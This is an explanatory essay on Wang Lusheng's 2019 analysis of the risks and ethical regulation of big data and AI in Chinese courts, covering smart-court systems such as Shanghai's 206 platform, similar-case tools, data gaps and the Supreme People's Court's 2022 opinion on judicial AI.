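# Wang Lusheng on the risks and ethical regulation of big data and AI in Chinese courts

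## Chinese courts and their technology before 2019

Wang Lusheng (王禄生), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, writes about data and artificial intelligence in the courts. In 2019 he published an article in the journal 法商研究 (*Studies in Law and Business*) on the risks of these technologies and their "ethical regulation" (伦理规制). He argues that big data and AI can change the nature of judging and who holds power in a court, and he proposes ethical rules for their use. His subject is judicial big data (司法大数据) and the software that uses it. Judicial big data consists of the judgments, case files and procedural records that courts hold in digital form and analyse by computer.

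Wang wrote during a large state programme to digitise the work of Chinese courts and automate parts of it. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also sets policy for the lower ones, has pursued what it calls smart courts (智慧法院) since 2016. By early 2019, some Chinese judges had software that checked the evidence in a criminal file, found similar past cases and drafted documents.

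### Why the courts wanted it

The most obvious reason was a shortage of judges, which Chinese lawyers describe with the stock phrase 案多人少, "many cases, few people". The judge quota reform, which followed a 2014 Communist Party decision on the legal system, made the shortage worse. The title of judge had covered court managers, administrators and enforcement officers as well as the people who heard cases, and the reform reserved the power to decide cases for a smaller and better-qualified group. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, reports that promotion became easier for the remaining judges and their pay rose a little, but their workload became much heavier. Asked in an interview about the courts' biggest challenges, Zhuhao Wang of the China University of Political Science and Law first mentioned the limited number of judges.

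Courts also decided similar cases differently, and "same case, same judgment" (同案同判) became a central goal of judicial reform in these years. The failures did the most harm in criminal justice. Papagianneas describes convictions that rested almost entirely on confessions, and officials who deliberately made basic procedural errors to meet the targets of anti-crime campaigns. In other cases, courts gave way when litigants protested or threatened to protest.

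Under the old case-approval system, a judgment became valid only once a court leader had signed it. In 2015 the SPC barred leaders from signing off on cases they had not heard, and made judges answerable for life for their own decisions. It still expected leaders to supervise sensitive cases, such as group disputes that might affect social stability. Many leaders no longer knew how much they could supervise, because a superior might treat it as illegal interference.

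*Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) describes a platform that the court in Yibin, Sichuan, had introduced by 2019. Each court chooses the kinds of case that will trigger a warning to the court above it. The platform tracks deadlines, logs every step and can freeze a case until the court president allows it to continue.

Scholars disagree about how much this last motive mattered. Much of the English-language work treats tighter control over judges as an unwelcome side effect of a drive for efficiency. In a 2021 article that Papagianneas discusses in his thesis, Stern and colleagues suspected that courts wanted political credit for technical achievements more than better administration. Papagianneas thinks closer control may have been a goal from the start, because Chinese courts are part of the government apparatus and the party-state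 never made judicial independence a priority. Official language supports his view. When Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, set out the smart court policy in 2016, he asked courts to "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process" and to standardise the conduct of judges.

### From online judgments to smart courts

In 1993, Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led the development of an expert system that could look up criminal law and reason through an individual case, according to *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* (2018), an article on the problems of building judicial AI. More than a hundred courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms used the system at some point.

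The courts lacked a large supply of text, and the SPC began to create one in 2013. It opened a national website, China Judgments Online, and ordered all courts to upload their decisions. In 2016 it tightened the rules to make it harder for judges to avoid publication, with exceptions for cases such as those involving minors or national security. Two sister sites streamed trials and let litigants follow the progress of their cases. The SPC presented all three sites as transparency measures. The legal scholars Ahl and Sprick, whom Papagianneas cites, doubt that a database of judgments does much for the ordinary public. They say it did more for oversight within the judiciary, by putting pressure on individual judges over the quality of their reasoning and helping the SPC extend its control over lower courts.

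A published judgment records only the end of a case, so a court needs the case file itself in digital form to automate work on a case still in progress. In 2016 the SPC told courts to digitise documents as each case proceeded. This made more work at first because staff had to scan the paper by hand.

Meanwhile, two provinces tried out "e-courts". Jilin moved its existing procedures online for all kinds of cases. Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a system for disputes over purchases on Alibaba's own shopping sites. The system used Alibaba's data and cloud services. According to Papagianneas, the legal scholar Xu saw a serious conflict of interest in this arrangement.

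The SPC introduced the term "smart court" in its annual work report in 2016. In April 2017 it issued an opinion (a policy directive to lower courts) on speeding up the construction of smart courts, which it defined as courts that use advanced information systems to handle all business online, disclose the whole process as the law requires and provide "all-round intelligent services". A court could meet much of this definition with good websites and electronic filing. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its national plan for AI. The plan's definition, quoted in The China Story's *Smart Courts*, is more specific about the technology. It calls for AI in the reading of legal documents and in evidence collection and case analysis, which are much closer to the judge's own job.

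Neither document prescribed a model. In Chinese reforms, the centre usually sets the goals and local authorities experiment, so courts bought or built their own systems, often with a local technology company. Hangzhou opened an internet court in August 2017, Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018, and provincial courts developed their own software assistants. Papagianneas concludes that no standard smart court exists. The SPC later complained that some courts had built tools their judges hardly used.

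### Shanghai's 206 system

The best known of the local systems is Shanghai's software for criminal cases. It is named after 6 February 2017, the day Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Party commission that oversees police, prosecutors and courts, visited the Shanghai High People's Court and gave it the task of developing the system. The court worked with the city's police and prosecutors and with iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition. Trial operation began less than three months later, on 3 May. In *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, the court's president, Cui (2017), gives a first-hand account of how the system works.

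Police, prosecutors and judges share one platform, and the evidence in a case goes into it as the case moves from one to the next. Several databases support the platform. By the end of June 2017, they held some 16 million judgments, 948,384 provisions of laws and judicial interpretations, 9,012 selected cases and 638 official documents on case handling.

The software first converts scanned pages into text with character recognition, and recordings with speech recognition. Language-processing programs then identify the people and things in the text, the relations between them and the legally relevant facts. The software tests the result against a list of the evidence that the offence requires. The lists differ by stage, so the police get one when they open a case and the court gets another at trial. By October 2017 the developers had finished lists for seven offences, including intentional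 homicide, theft and telecoms fraud, with 1,039 separate standards. Machine learning extracts much of the information, but officials set the standards. The software checks each piece of evidence alone, then whether the pieces fit together, and also whether the officers followed the right procedure.

The system gives the user a checklist of the evidence needed at that stage and prompts about defects and contradictions. Other functions help to assess whether the police have grounds for an arrest and how dangerous a suspect is. At trial, the system can display evidence in the courtroom, suggest similar cases, offer a reference point for the sentence and draft documents. Papagianneas, who goes through a list of 26 functions in his thesis, adds that it can generate the judgment in simple cases under summary procedure. A human still makes the final decision.

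Cui argued that outside pressure could not corrupt the software, because it has no material desires or feelings, and that a common standard would stop police errors from carrying through to the verdict. The trial results he reports are modest compared with these expectations. By the end of October 2017, 25 pilot organisations had put 65 cases and 20,192 pieces of evidence through the system, which had found 48 flaws, or fewer than one per case, with about 310 pieces of evidence in each. Because Cui does not report how many of these flaws an attentive prosecutor would have caught anyway, or how many the software missed, the figures show little beyond the fact that the system ran.

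Pan Yonglu (潘庸鲁, 2018), one of Cui's own officials, set a tighter limit in *人工智能介入司法领域路径分析*, an analysis of how AI might enter the judicial field. Pan argued that AI could not yet decide which evidence to accept or how much weight it deserved, and that it should assist judges and never replace them. On paper, 206 stays within that limit, because it checks whether required items are present and consistent, not whether to believe them. That limit is harder to keep in a busy court, where a judge has less reason to look afresh at a file that has already passed every check.

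Liu (2022), in *Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related objection to the shared design. If prosecutors review the police file with the same software and standard as the police, they will probably reach the same conclusion, and the three bodies that ought to check one another start to resemble stations on an assembly line. The defence has no access to the system. Papagianneas sees a possible benefit for the courts in the same design. Chinese courts are administratively weaker than the police and find it hard to challenge police evidence, so software that enforces the rules on evidence could give judges some leverage. Stern and colleagues found that police and prosecutors resisted the system because it added to their work, which suggests that it constrained them at least a little. There is little evidence on whether it changed any verdicts.

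The system also monitors judges. It records every step taken on the platform and makes audio and video recordings of pre-trial meetings, judges' deliberations on cases, and even meetings of the adjudication committee, the body of senior court members that discusses difficult or sensitive cases.

### How a similar-case tool works

A similar-case tool has the narrower function of finding past cases like the one before the judge. The SPC's version is part of Faxin (法信), a legal database that the court began developing in 2012 and launched in 2016. Papagianneas's thesis sets out the steps for Faxin 2.0, a later version that courts can embed in the software their judges use to handle cases. Faxin 2.0 was not complete until around 2020, but the basic service of finding similar cases predates Wang's article.

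The tool labels the contents of the electronic case file, identifying the legal relationship between the parties, the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis of the claim. It combines these labels into a "portrait" of the case and searches for past cases with a matching portrait. It ranks the results by their status as well as their similarity. Guiding cases, which the SPC selects for lower courts to follow, come first, followed by what the SPC calls typical cases and then reference cases from the provincial high courts. The tool ranks other decisions by the level of the court that made them.

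The judge sees a summary of the case, the ranked list and the legal provisions that seem to apply, with their revision history, purpose and related rules. The judge can correct the labels, which matters because a wrong label produces the wrong precedents. Much of the other preparation happens without the judge.

Some courts built such tools to ease judges' workload. The high court of Jiangxi province developed a "judge e-assistant" that suggests similar cases and generates procedural documents. The court presented it as relief for front-line judges and contrasted it with systems designed for supervision. But the tool also records each procedural decision, and managers can use the record. Papagianneas compared it with the Yibin platform and found that, although the two were built for nearly opposite reasons, both led to more supervision of judges and less room for discretion.

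### The debate of 2018 and Wang's place in it

Officials were enthusiastic about judicial AI, but there was too little data to match their ambitions. *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* lists the small amount of usable data first among the data problems of judicial AI. Police, prosecutors and courts kept separate databases, and secrecy prevented them from sharing data freely. Even within one institution, some employees could not see all the data. The courts also failed to use the universities' older and better-organised databases. Zuo Weimin (左卫民, 2019), in *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), compared the discussion of legal AI with its practice and found that it had more support from government and academics in China than in many other countries, but a cool reception in the courts. He attributed the cool reception to poor preparation, insufficient legal data and the limits of the technology.

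In 2018 Wang published an article in 中国法律评论 (*China Law Review*) on the technical obstacles to judicial AI, and another in 法学论坛 (*Legal Forum*) on the conflicting ways people talked about it.

Wang was close to the people building these systems. In 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology gave Southeast University's law school 71.24 million yuan to develop technology that would make litigation easier for the public. The law schools at Tsinghua University and Sichuan University, where Zuo worked, received smaller grants for related work. Some of the best-informed critics of court technology therefore worked at schools that the state was funding to develop it.

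According to Southeast University School of Law's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025), by November 2024 Wang was president of that association and director of the university's Social Science Department. At the conference, the university released a large language model for legal work, and Wang and local court presidents opened a digital law workstation in Nantong.

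## The risks Wang described in 2019

Wang accepted that basic digitisation may make courts more efficient. *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice*, Papagianneas's (2021) review of the Chinese debate, also cites him for the view that technology can help to make outcomes consistent. He objected to software that analyses the cases themselves. Most of Wang's claims in this section come from Papagianneas's summary. Papagianneas groups the objections by the reform goals they affect: efficiency, consistency, transparency and fairness.

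### Efficiency and the nature of judging

Courts badly needed the extra speed. *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how to divide work between judges and software, reports that courts received about 5.35 million cases in 2000 and 28 million in 2018. A trial-support system at the Hebei High People's Court handled 110,000 cases and generated 780,000 documents in less than a year. The article also reports that speech recognition shortens an average hearing by 20 to 30 per cent compared with a clerk's typing. These savings are mostly clerical, and the judge still reads the file and decides the case.

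Wang thought big-data analysis and algorithms were different because they risk weakening the judiciary's "inherent attributes", the features that make an activity judging. Papagianneas does not list these attributes, but Pan Yonglu, the Shanghai court official, had named several in 2018: judges hear cases in person and take responsibility for the result, much of their experience is tacit, and the law leaves some choices to their discretion. *Human Judges* mentions other skills that are hard to put into data, such as noticing a dispute the parties have not stated and listening patiently to people in distress.

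Software can weaken these attributes without deciding anything. A judge who reads a scanned file still has to work out what happened and what should follow, but one who uses a similar-case tool may see a likely outcome before finishing that work. *Human Judges* argues that this change is good because judges often reach a conclusion by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, whereas a prediction makes them argue first. That may be true of a judge who has time and doubts the prediction, but a judge with too many cases can just as easily adopt the prediction as a first intuition.

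Wang also warned that officials could come to treat judicial reform as a technical problem, expecting new software to fix what only institutional reform can. One example is inconsistent judgments, which Papagianneas attributes to a lack of expertise, vague laws and vested interests. A search tool can show an inexperienced judge how others decided, but it cannot make a vague statute precise or stop a local government from pressuring the court. Officials can still report the new tool as progress on consistency.

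Some scholars came close to treating speed as fairness. Pan wrote in 2017 that "judicial efficiency is judicial justice in a sense". Papagianneas objects in his thesis that a faster trial is not necessarily fairer, and cites research on divorce by He and by Michelson, who both found that Chinese courts' concern with efficiency perpetuated discriminatory, gendered outcomes.

### Authority inside the court

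Wang expected the software to change who holds authority in a court. He described automated justice as a new form of knowledge production, in which technical knowledge becomes more important than legal knowledge. Judges skilled with the tools might become better at deciding cases, however well they know the law, and might eventually have more authority than their colleagues.

This could happen with a similar-case tool, for example. If a case file has the wrong label, a judge who corrects it gets useful precedents, while a colleague with the same legal training who trusts it gets misleading ones. The meaning of "better" is less clear. If a court measures judges by their speed and agreement with earlier decisions, skill with the tool will improve a judge's record even if the judgments become no fairer. Wang was making a prediction, and scholars had little evidence to test it. Only six of the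 55 articles that Papagianneas collected included a case study, a survey or visits to courts.

*Human Judges* recommends training judges in AI so that they can supervise the algorithms and avoid relying on them blindly. This would make judges less dependent on engineers, but it would also reward technical knowledge and so speed up the shift that worried Wang.

Other scholars thought power would move away from judges. Papagianneas reports that Ji Weidong and Sun feared algorithms would take over decision-making and judges would become mere administrators. In *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, Ji describes the changes to trials as a challenge to the institutions of the rule of law and urges caution. In *Towards Just AI*, Dou and Dou (2025) expect judges to share fact-finding with data engineers and software designers. In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, Zheng Xi (郑曦, 2025) argues that technology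 companies already take part in adjudication in substance.

Court leaders may gain the most. In *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under Observation"), Fan Chuanming (樊传明) describes how supervisors who once checked a case before and after the trial can now follow it at every stage, because the judge's conduct is visible and recorded. There is better evidence for this shift than for the rise of the technically skilled judge. The platforms in Yibin and Shanghai already allow this supervision, and even judges who are excellent with the software remain subject to the platforms' controls.

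### Black boxes and the parties

Wang was among the scholars who argued that a black box works against openness, in response to the official policy that technology would make courts more transparent. A learning algorithm may change so much with experience that even its developers no longer know exactly how it works. *Human Judges* cites Wang for a related claim, that the way a program learns still depends on what its designer wrote in advance. The two claims are compatible because designers choose the data and the training method, but training then adjusts so many internal values that nobody can explain a particular recommendation.

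The objection applies more to some court tools than others. A defence lawyer could read the evidence lists in Shanghai's 206 system if the court released them, but a program that predicts a sentence from thousands of past cases is harder to explain.

Secrecy can also come from ownership. In a 2019 article that Papagianneas discusses, Li and Wang (a different Wang) worried about courts' dependence on private developers. To automate a task, a developer must turn legal rules into code, which may be a company's intellectual property. Publishing the code would remove this secrecy but would not explain what a trained program had learned.

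Papagianneas does not attribute to Wang any argument about the parties' procedural rights, which black boxes directly affect. Li Siyuan (李思远, 2022), in *人工智能时代被告人质证权实现中的隐忧及其消解*, examines a defendant's right to challenge evidence. Li draws on the American case of Loomis, who objected to the use of COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. A defendant can question a witness but can ask little about a score whose basis is hidden. Li proposes extending the right of challenge to the data as well as the evidence.

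Dou and Dou add that a person who suspects discrimination needs to find similar cases with different outcomes, which becomes harder as the software takes more factors into account. Many people never suspect anything because they assume that a computer is objective.

### Fair outcomes

Chinese lawyers distinguish procedural justice, which requires proper steps, from substantive justice, which requires a fair outcome. Wang thought technology could contribute little to substantive justice. He argued that technology is only a means of achieving justice, and that its advantages in one context can undermine the goals of reform in another.

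Consistency is one such advantage. In a routine loan dispute, equal treatment may be most of what fairness requires. In a theft case, a fair sentence may also depend on the defendant's remorse, compensation to the victim or family responsibilities, which Dou and Dou list among the things algorithms may miss. Programmers can include some of these factors, such as compensation, which a judgment may record. But someone has to hear the defendant to decide whether the remorse is sincere. Ma Changshan (马长山, 2020) similarly argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that in difficult cases AI can promote formal justice, the equal application of rules, but can hardly achieve substantive justice.

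In a 2018 article on the problems of building judicial AI, which Papagianneas discusses, Cheng saw a similar danger in the treatment of evidence. Before software can decide whether the evidence is sufficient, a programmer must give each type of evidence a weight and set a threshold for conviction. German courts once worked in a similar way. Under the Carolina, the criminal code of 1532, a confession was complete proof, while one witness counted for half, so a conviction without a confession needed two. Cheng worried that officers who know the weights can supply whatever evidence reaches the threshold, and the judge can then do little except convict.

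### Missing judgments

Similar-case tools depend on the record of past cases, which has gaps. These gaps make Wang's worries more serious, though Papagianneas attributes no argument about data quality or bias to him. China Judgments Online grew to more than 100 million documents, according to *Human Judges*, but the collection may not be representative because the SPC exempted some kinds of case from publication. Zuo and Wang Chanyuan (2020) say in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China* that the site poses problems for research based on big data.

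Gaps in the published judgments can mislead a tool that learns from them. Suppose the courts of one province decide 1,000 theft cases and give half the defendants probation and half prison. They publish 40 per cent of the probation judgments and 80 per cent of the prison judgments. The public database then contains 200 probation judgments and 400 prison judgments, so probation makes up only a third of the cases the tool learns from. A judge who gives probation in half of cases, as the province's courts actually do, would look lenient compared with that data.

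The difference between the two publication rates causes this error. If the courts published 40 per cent of both kinds, the database would be smaller but would have the correct share, with 200 judgments of each kind. Enlarging the database to 100,000 cases with the same gap would not help, because probation would still appear in only a third of them.

The error grows if judges follow the tool. Suppose they give probation in a third of the next 1,000 cases, and the publication rates stay the same. About 133 judgments with probation and 533 with prison are then published, so probation makes up a fifth of the data for a tool trained only on the new judgments. If judges follow that figure too, the share falls to a ninth in the next version's data.

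A court that knows the publication rates can correct the error by counting each published probation judgment twice. It can also train the software on its own files, including the unpublished ones. A company or researcher with access only to the public site may not be able to do either.

Even complete files can be misleading. Dou and Dou give the example of China's "floating population", migrants who live away from the place where they are registered. Police and prosecutors arrest them at a higher rate than local residents and release them on bail less often. Dou and Dou attribute this mainly to the migrants' mobility, regional differences in administration and vague rules on arrest. Software that treats arrests as a measure of criminality will rate migrants as more dangerous. If officials then detain more of them, the new records will seem to confirm the rating.

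### The reply that tools only assist

Several scholars dismissed the fear that machines would take over from judges. They argued that judging requires value judgements about human affairs and that computers have no values, so software can only support judges. This is a reasonable answer to predictions of fully automated justice but a weaker one to Wang, whose argument does not depend on judges being replaced. Papagianneas points out that technology can reduce human agency or repeat human biases without replacing anyone.

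*Human Judges*, which itself argues that AI is only a helper, gives an example from Shanghai, where the 206 system warns a judge whose decision differs from the higher court's by more than 85 per cent, by the system's measure. If the judge insists, the system sends the case to the court president for discussion. The judge is still free to disagree, but doing so takes more effort than agreeing because the judge must defend the decision to the president.

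Chinese judges have other reasons to agree with the algorithm. They face lifelong liability, and Ji argued that a judge can shift the blame by deferring to the algorithm. Fan adds that performance assessments push judges towards standard results, and that the resulting uniformity can be merely formal.

*Human Judges* acknowledges that over-reliance could turn judges into the software's assistants. To prevent this, it proposes that judges bear the main responsibility for errors and that the algorithm's provider or the court bear a secondary share. Whether this would work depends on whether following a bad suggestion counts as a defence. If it does, heavier responsibility will encourage judges to follow the software more closely. Courts could measure how much the tools constrain judges by recording how often judges reject suggestions, and whether they do so less often when rejections go to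 the court president.

### The reply that discretion should shrink

In a 2018 article that Papagianneas discusses, Wu treats restricting judges as desirable. He asks how much discretion judges should have under a given legal system and whether computers should regulate it. He answers that greater consistency requires less discretion, and Papagianneas takes this to mean that automation is the main way to achieve it.

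This reply is harder for Wang to answer because it treats the risk he described as a benefit. The courts' record also gives it some support, since the same discretion that lets a judge consider a defendant's circumstances had let judges convict on little more than a confession or give in to protesters. Papagianneas thinks the reformers probably wanted judges to have less discretion.

In the same year, Qian objected that courts also interpret the law, and that tight restrictions would reduce them to another law enforcement agency. Papagianneas also sees a political difficulty, because the party-state expects local courts to settle conflicts and maintain social stability, which requires discretion. Officials who demand strict uniformity may therefore want exceptions in sensitive cases.

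Wu's solution also shifts some discretion to the people who decide which past cases the software uses, how it measures similarity and when it issues a warning. *Human Judges* notes that the people who arranged the legal rules for the 206 system brought their own values, academic judgements and policy views to the work. Their choices then affect every case in which the system applies those rules. Dou and Dou similarly argue that a biased algorithm can repeat its bias in case after case, whereas one judge's decision has little influence on later cases. In the theft example, if every judge in the province matched the tool's figure, sentencing would become more uniform, as Wu wants, but the number of people who receive probation would fall from 500 to about 333 in every thousand, solely because of a gap in the database.

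## The ethical rules Wang proposed and the rules courts adopted

Wang's rules are much harder to trace than his warnings, although his title includes the phrase "ethical regulation". Papagianneas reports the warnings but not the rules. *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* cites Wang on how programs learn, and Zheng Xi, writing in the same journal in 2025, cites an earlier article by Wang. None of them lists Wang's principles, names the body that would apply them or explains what would happen after a breach.

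They also do not explain why he turned to ethics, or whether he wanted a statute as well. A lawyer in 2019 had practical reasons to start with principles. Courts were buying different systems from different companies, and a detailed law might have been out of date within a few years. Even in 2025, Zheng thought a single compulsory national standard for court AI would be very difficult to write, and preferred voluntary industry standards developed from the companies' own. Some of what worried Wang is also hard to prohibit, such as a court starting to defer to the judge who is best with the software.

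Wang's warnings show that, besides banning robot judges, the rules would need to specify who else in the court may use the software's results and who may find out how it reached them.

### The European charter

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which most European states belong, published an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018, a few months before Wang's article. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency with impartiality and fairness, and user control. Neither the timing nor a similar principle in both texts would show that Wang used the charter.

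The charter's principle of user control is the most relevant to Wang's concerns. A judge should be able to review the decisions and data behind a software result, and should be free to depart from that result because of the particular features of the case. The parties also count as users. They should be told clearly if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and they should be able to object and have a court hear the case directly.

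Transparency under the charter includes outside audits. But the charter is not a treaty and sets no penalty for courts that ignore it. Defendants in Europe have to rely on binding law, such as the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 2022

The Supreme People's Court issued national rules on AI for China's courts on 8 December 2022, in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The document is a judicial policy, like the smart court opinion of 2017, and took effect the same day. Five of its 20 articles set out principles.

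| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Security and legality (安全合法) | Courts may not use AI that breaks the law. Products must protect state secrets, data and privacy. |
| Fairness and justice (公平公正) | Products must not discriminate, and flaws in data or models must not affect the fairness of a trial or its result. |
| Supporting adjudication (辅助审判) | AI may not replace the judge, however advanced it becomes. |
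| Transparency and credibility (透明可信) | Responsible bodies must be able to examine and test each part of a system. Products must come with a plain explanation of their functions, performance and limits. |
| Public order and good customs (公序良俗) | Developers must build "core socialist values" into the technology, and its use must not harm the public interest or public morals. |

Much of this resembles the European charter, but the SPC opens with national security, where the charter opens with fundamental rights. The two also differ in their audience for transparency. The SPC's transparency principle gives access to 相关责任主体 ("relevant responsible bodies") and does not mention defendants or their lawyers. A company could therefore satisfy the principle by explaining its program to a court's technical office without the defence learning anything about it.

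The SPC bases its opinion on Party policy and state plans, including the 2017 national plan for AI, and does not name any scholars. Nothing in the text connects the opinion to Wang's article or the charter.

### Who decides and who is responsible

Article 5 limits AI to assisting judges. Judicial personnel must make every decision, the judicial body hearing the case must exercise the power to judge, and whoever decides bears the final responsibility. All users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. Many judges had already declined it in practice. Judges in local courts complained to Zheng that the systems were not very intelligent and were unpleasant to use, and some refused to use them.

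Article 5 addresses the fear of automated judgment by ruling out software that decides cases, but it does less about the shift of authority that Wang described. It allows courts to use AI results as a reference for "judicial supervision and management" as well as for deciding cases, and article 10 tells courts to support software that warns when a judgment deviates from others (裁判偏离度预警). Such software can alert a judge's superiors to an unusual decision, and they can then put pressure on the judge without anyone violating article 5.

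The rule on responsibility has a similar weakness. It is simple, and it stops a judge from blaming the machine. But Zheng points out that personal liability makes sense only if the judge decided alone. If a company's product shaped the decision, the judge and the company can blame each other for a wrong decision. The SPC does not mention the secondary share of responsibility that *Human Judges* would give the supplier or the court.

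### Enforcement

The SPC leaves most enforcement to later arrangements. Article 20 calls for ethical reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments, through mechanisms such as a judicial AI ethics committee (司法人工智能伦理委员会). It does not specify who sits on the committee, when a review must happen or whether the committee can stop a court from using a product. Article 7 calls for a mechanism to investigate responsibility but does not describe it. The opinion contains no penalties and no complaints procedure for the parties, and it does not address whether a judgment based on a faulty or secret program is valid.

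Other laws fill part of the gap. Zheng notes that a company whose carelessness leads to a data leak can be liable under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Those laws are much less useful when a program gives bad advice without leaking any data.

Checking the advice requires technical skill, and the courts went to companies because they lacked it. Zheng describes judges and regulators as nearly technically illiterate when they deal with suppliers, who can also invoke trade secrets. He also doesn't expect companies to police themselves, because strict checks cost money and companies aim to make a profit. iFlytek, which helped to build Shanghai's 206 system, earned 728 million yuan from its products for courts, police and related bodies in 2023. The SPC's priorities conflict here. It wants systems that reviewers can explain and test, but in article 19 it also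 tells courts to support patents and software copyright and to protect intellectual property.

The Supreme People's Court's opinion is mainly a plan for expanding the use of AI in courts. Ten of its articles list uses for AI and the systems that courts should build. The court wanted a fairly complete set of applications by 2025 and wants its principles to have wide public acceptance by 2030, but it set no target for how many systems should pass a review.

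### Programs that write judgments

The SPC issued its opinion only days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it had already anticipated some uses of such technology in courts. Article 8 supports software that drafts and checks legal documents, and article 16 lists large language models for judicial use among the technologies that researchers should develop.

Courts soon had such tools. Zheng describes a platform that the Xiangzhou District Court in Zhuhai, Guangdong, put into service on 29 September 2024. It runs on a large model the court trained itself, reportedly the first from a court at the lowest level, and it answers legal questions, prepares outlines and writes judgments. The Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate Court has an assistant that reads the original judgment, the contracts and the parties' pleadings, compares the facts and summarises the points in dispute. Chinese courts are under strong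 pressure to use these tools because they took in 45.57 million cases in 2023, 15.6 per cent more than the year before.

Article 5 applies to these programs because it covers AI at any level of development. Unlike a list of similar cases, a draft judgment supplies the reasons as well as the result, and a judge can adopt all of it with a few corrections. The article makes the draft a "reference" but doesn't specify how much of the work the judge must redo. The SPC requires a label explaining what a product can do, but not one marking the passages the product wrote. Zheng mentions a judge in Colombia who consulted ChatGPT and quoted the exchange in his judgment, which let lawyers see what he had done and argue about it. The 2022 opinion does not require Chinese judges to make the same disclosure.

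### A warning about a sentence

Suppose a man has stolen a motorbike, returned it and compensated the owner, and the judge plans to give him probation. The court's software puts the usual sentence at eight to twelve months in prison and warns the judge that the planned sentence differs from the usual one.

The judge may still choose probation, because article 5 makes the warning only a reference. The SPC does not require judges to give written reasons for departing from the software's range, but it does not stop local courts from requiring them.

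What happens next depends on the local system. According to Ma, who relies on an official in the SPC's judicial reform office, if the judge insists on the judgment, 206 sends it to the 庭长, the head of the judge's division. *Human Judges* uses "President" here, probably a loose translation of the same title. The division head can ask about the sentence and argue against it, but since the 2015 reform, a head who did not sit on the case has had no power to replace probation with prison.

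The judge's freedom to avoid all this by switching the software off depends heavily on who counts as a "user". Article 5 says users may leave at any time, but the opinion does not define the term. The SPC lists deviation warnings under court management, where the user may be the division head and not the judge. If so, the head would still receive the warning after the judge stopped using the tool.

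The judge may also change the sentence to eight months, either for a good reason, such as similar cases showing the importance of an earlier conviction that the judge had overlooked, or to avoid an awkward conversation. The final judgment would look the same either way. Zheng adds another reason to distrust the change, the anchoring effect, in which people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it. He recommends training judges to recognise this. Training might help with anchoring, but it would do little for a judge who understands the effect and still wants to avoid trouble with a superior. A court could learn more by keeping the planned sentence, the warning and the final sentence together, then checking how often judges change the sentence and in which direction.

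The defendant has much weaker rights. The SPC does not require anyone to tell him about the warning or show him the range. He is a "user" of a court chatbot if he asks it how to file a document, but not of the tool that compares his sentence with other people's. He can still describe his circumstances at the hearing and appeal the sentence. But if the judgment does not mention the software, his lawyer will not know to argue that the software chose the wrong comparison cases.

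The European charter would help the defendant more, at least in principle, because he should learn that AI had processed his case. Chinese scholars have suggested ways to close the gap. Li Siyuan would let defendants challenge data, set clear limits on where courts may use AI, and strengthen the technical side of defence work. Zheng would make companies disclose technology that has a major effect on a fair trial or on core rights, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement between the court, the company and the person affected. The agreement would protect the company's secrets, but a defendant would have to know about the warning before he could ask for anything, and he would need an expert to make use of what he saw.

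The supplier must provide a lawful product that does not discriminate, explain its functions and limits in plain terms, and let the responsible bodies examine it. For this tool, a useful explanation would have to show how it arrived at eight to twelve months. Ma reports that the theft model in 206 was trained on 300,000 cases from across the country. Even for a sample that large, someone had to choose the years and places. The same developers based their evidence standards for homicide on 591 Shanghai cases from 2012 to 2016, and Ma warns that a small change in the period or area can produce very different data. Sentencing policy also changes, so older cases may reflect harsher sentences than courts now give.

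The supplier also has to decide how to measure the distance between probation and a prison term. Six months in prison is closer to eight months than to twelve, but probation is a different kind of punishment, so any formula for its distance from prison depends on a human choice. That choice determines which judges receive warnings. Court officials and engineers currently make most of these decisions. Ma would bring legislators, scholars, lawyers and members of the public into the design of such systems.

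If the range is wrong because the data left out many probation cases, the tool breaches the SPC's fairness principle. The opinion does not require the court to check the range against its complete files before using the tool, or to reopen earlier sentences if it finds the error later. Zheng would let courts end a contract with a company that supplies a poor product, and he opposes exclusive deals so that courts can switch to another supplier. He would also let a company escape liability if its error rate met an agreed standard. That may be reasonable for a developer, since no program is free of errors. But if the man went to prison because of one of the tolerated errors, the supplier would owe him nothing, and the final responsibility would rest with the judge who had followed the tool's advice.

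## How the analysis was used and tested after 2019

Papagianneas and *Human Judges* both cite Wang's 2019 article, but other scholars cite different articles of his. Zheng cites one from 2018 on the conflict between the language of technology and the language of judging. Zhang Qichen (张琪琛, 2025) cites Wang's other 2018 article, on technical obstacles, in a study of a county court, *红利差异与组织失序* ("Unequal Dividends and Organisational Disorder"). Fan cites one from 2021.

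These works are too few to show how widely the 2019 article is read, and there is no dated citation count. English-language readers depend heavily on Papagianneas for the article's contents, so it matters how he chose and sorted his material.

### Wang among the scholars of 2019

In November 2019 Papagianneas ran four keyword searches in CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic journals. He limited them to leading journals in law and politics, excluded papers with no citations and fewer than six pages, and kept 55 articles by 64 authors. About 85 per cent of the articles dated from 2018 or 2019. Universities employed 80 per cent of the authors, and courts and other judicial bodies employed 17 per cent. The citation rule may have excluded some recent criticism, because new articles have had little time to be cited.

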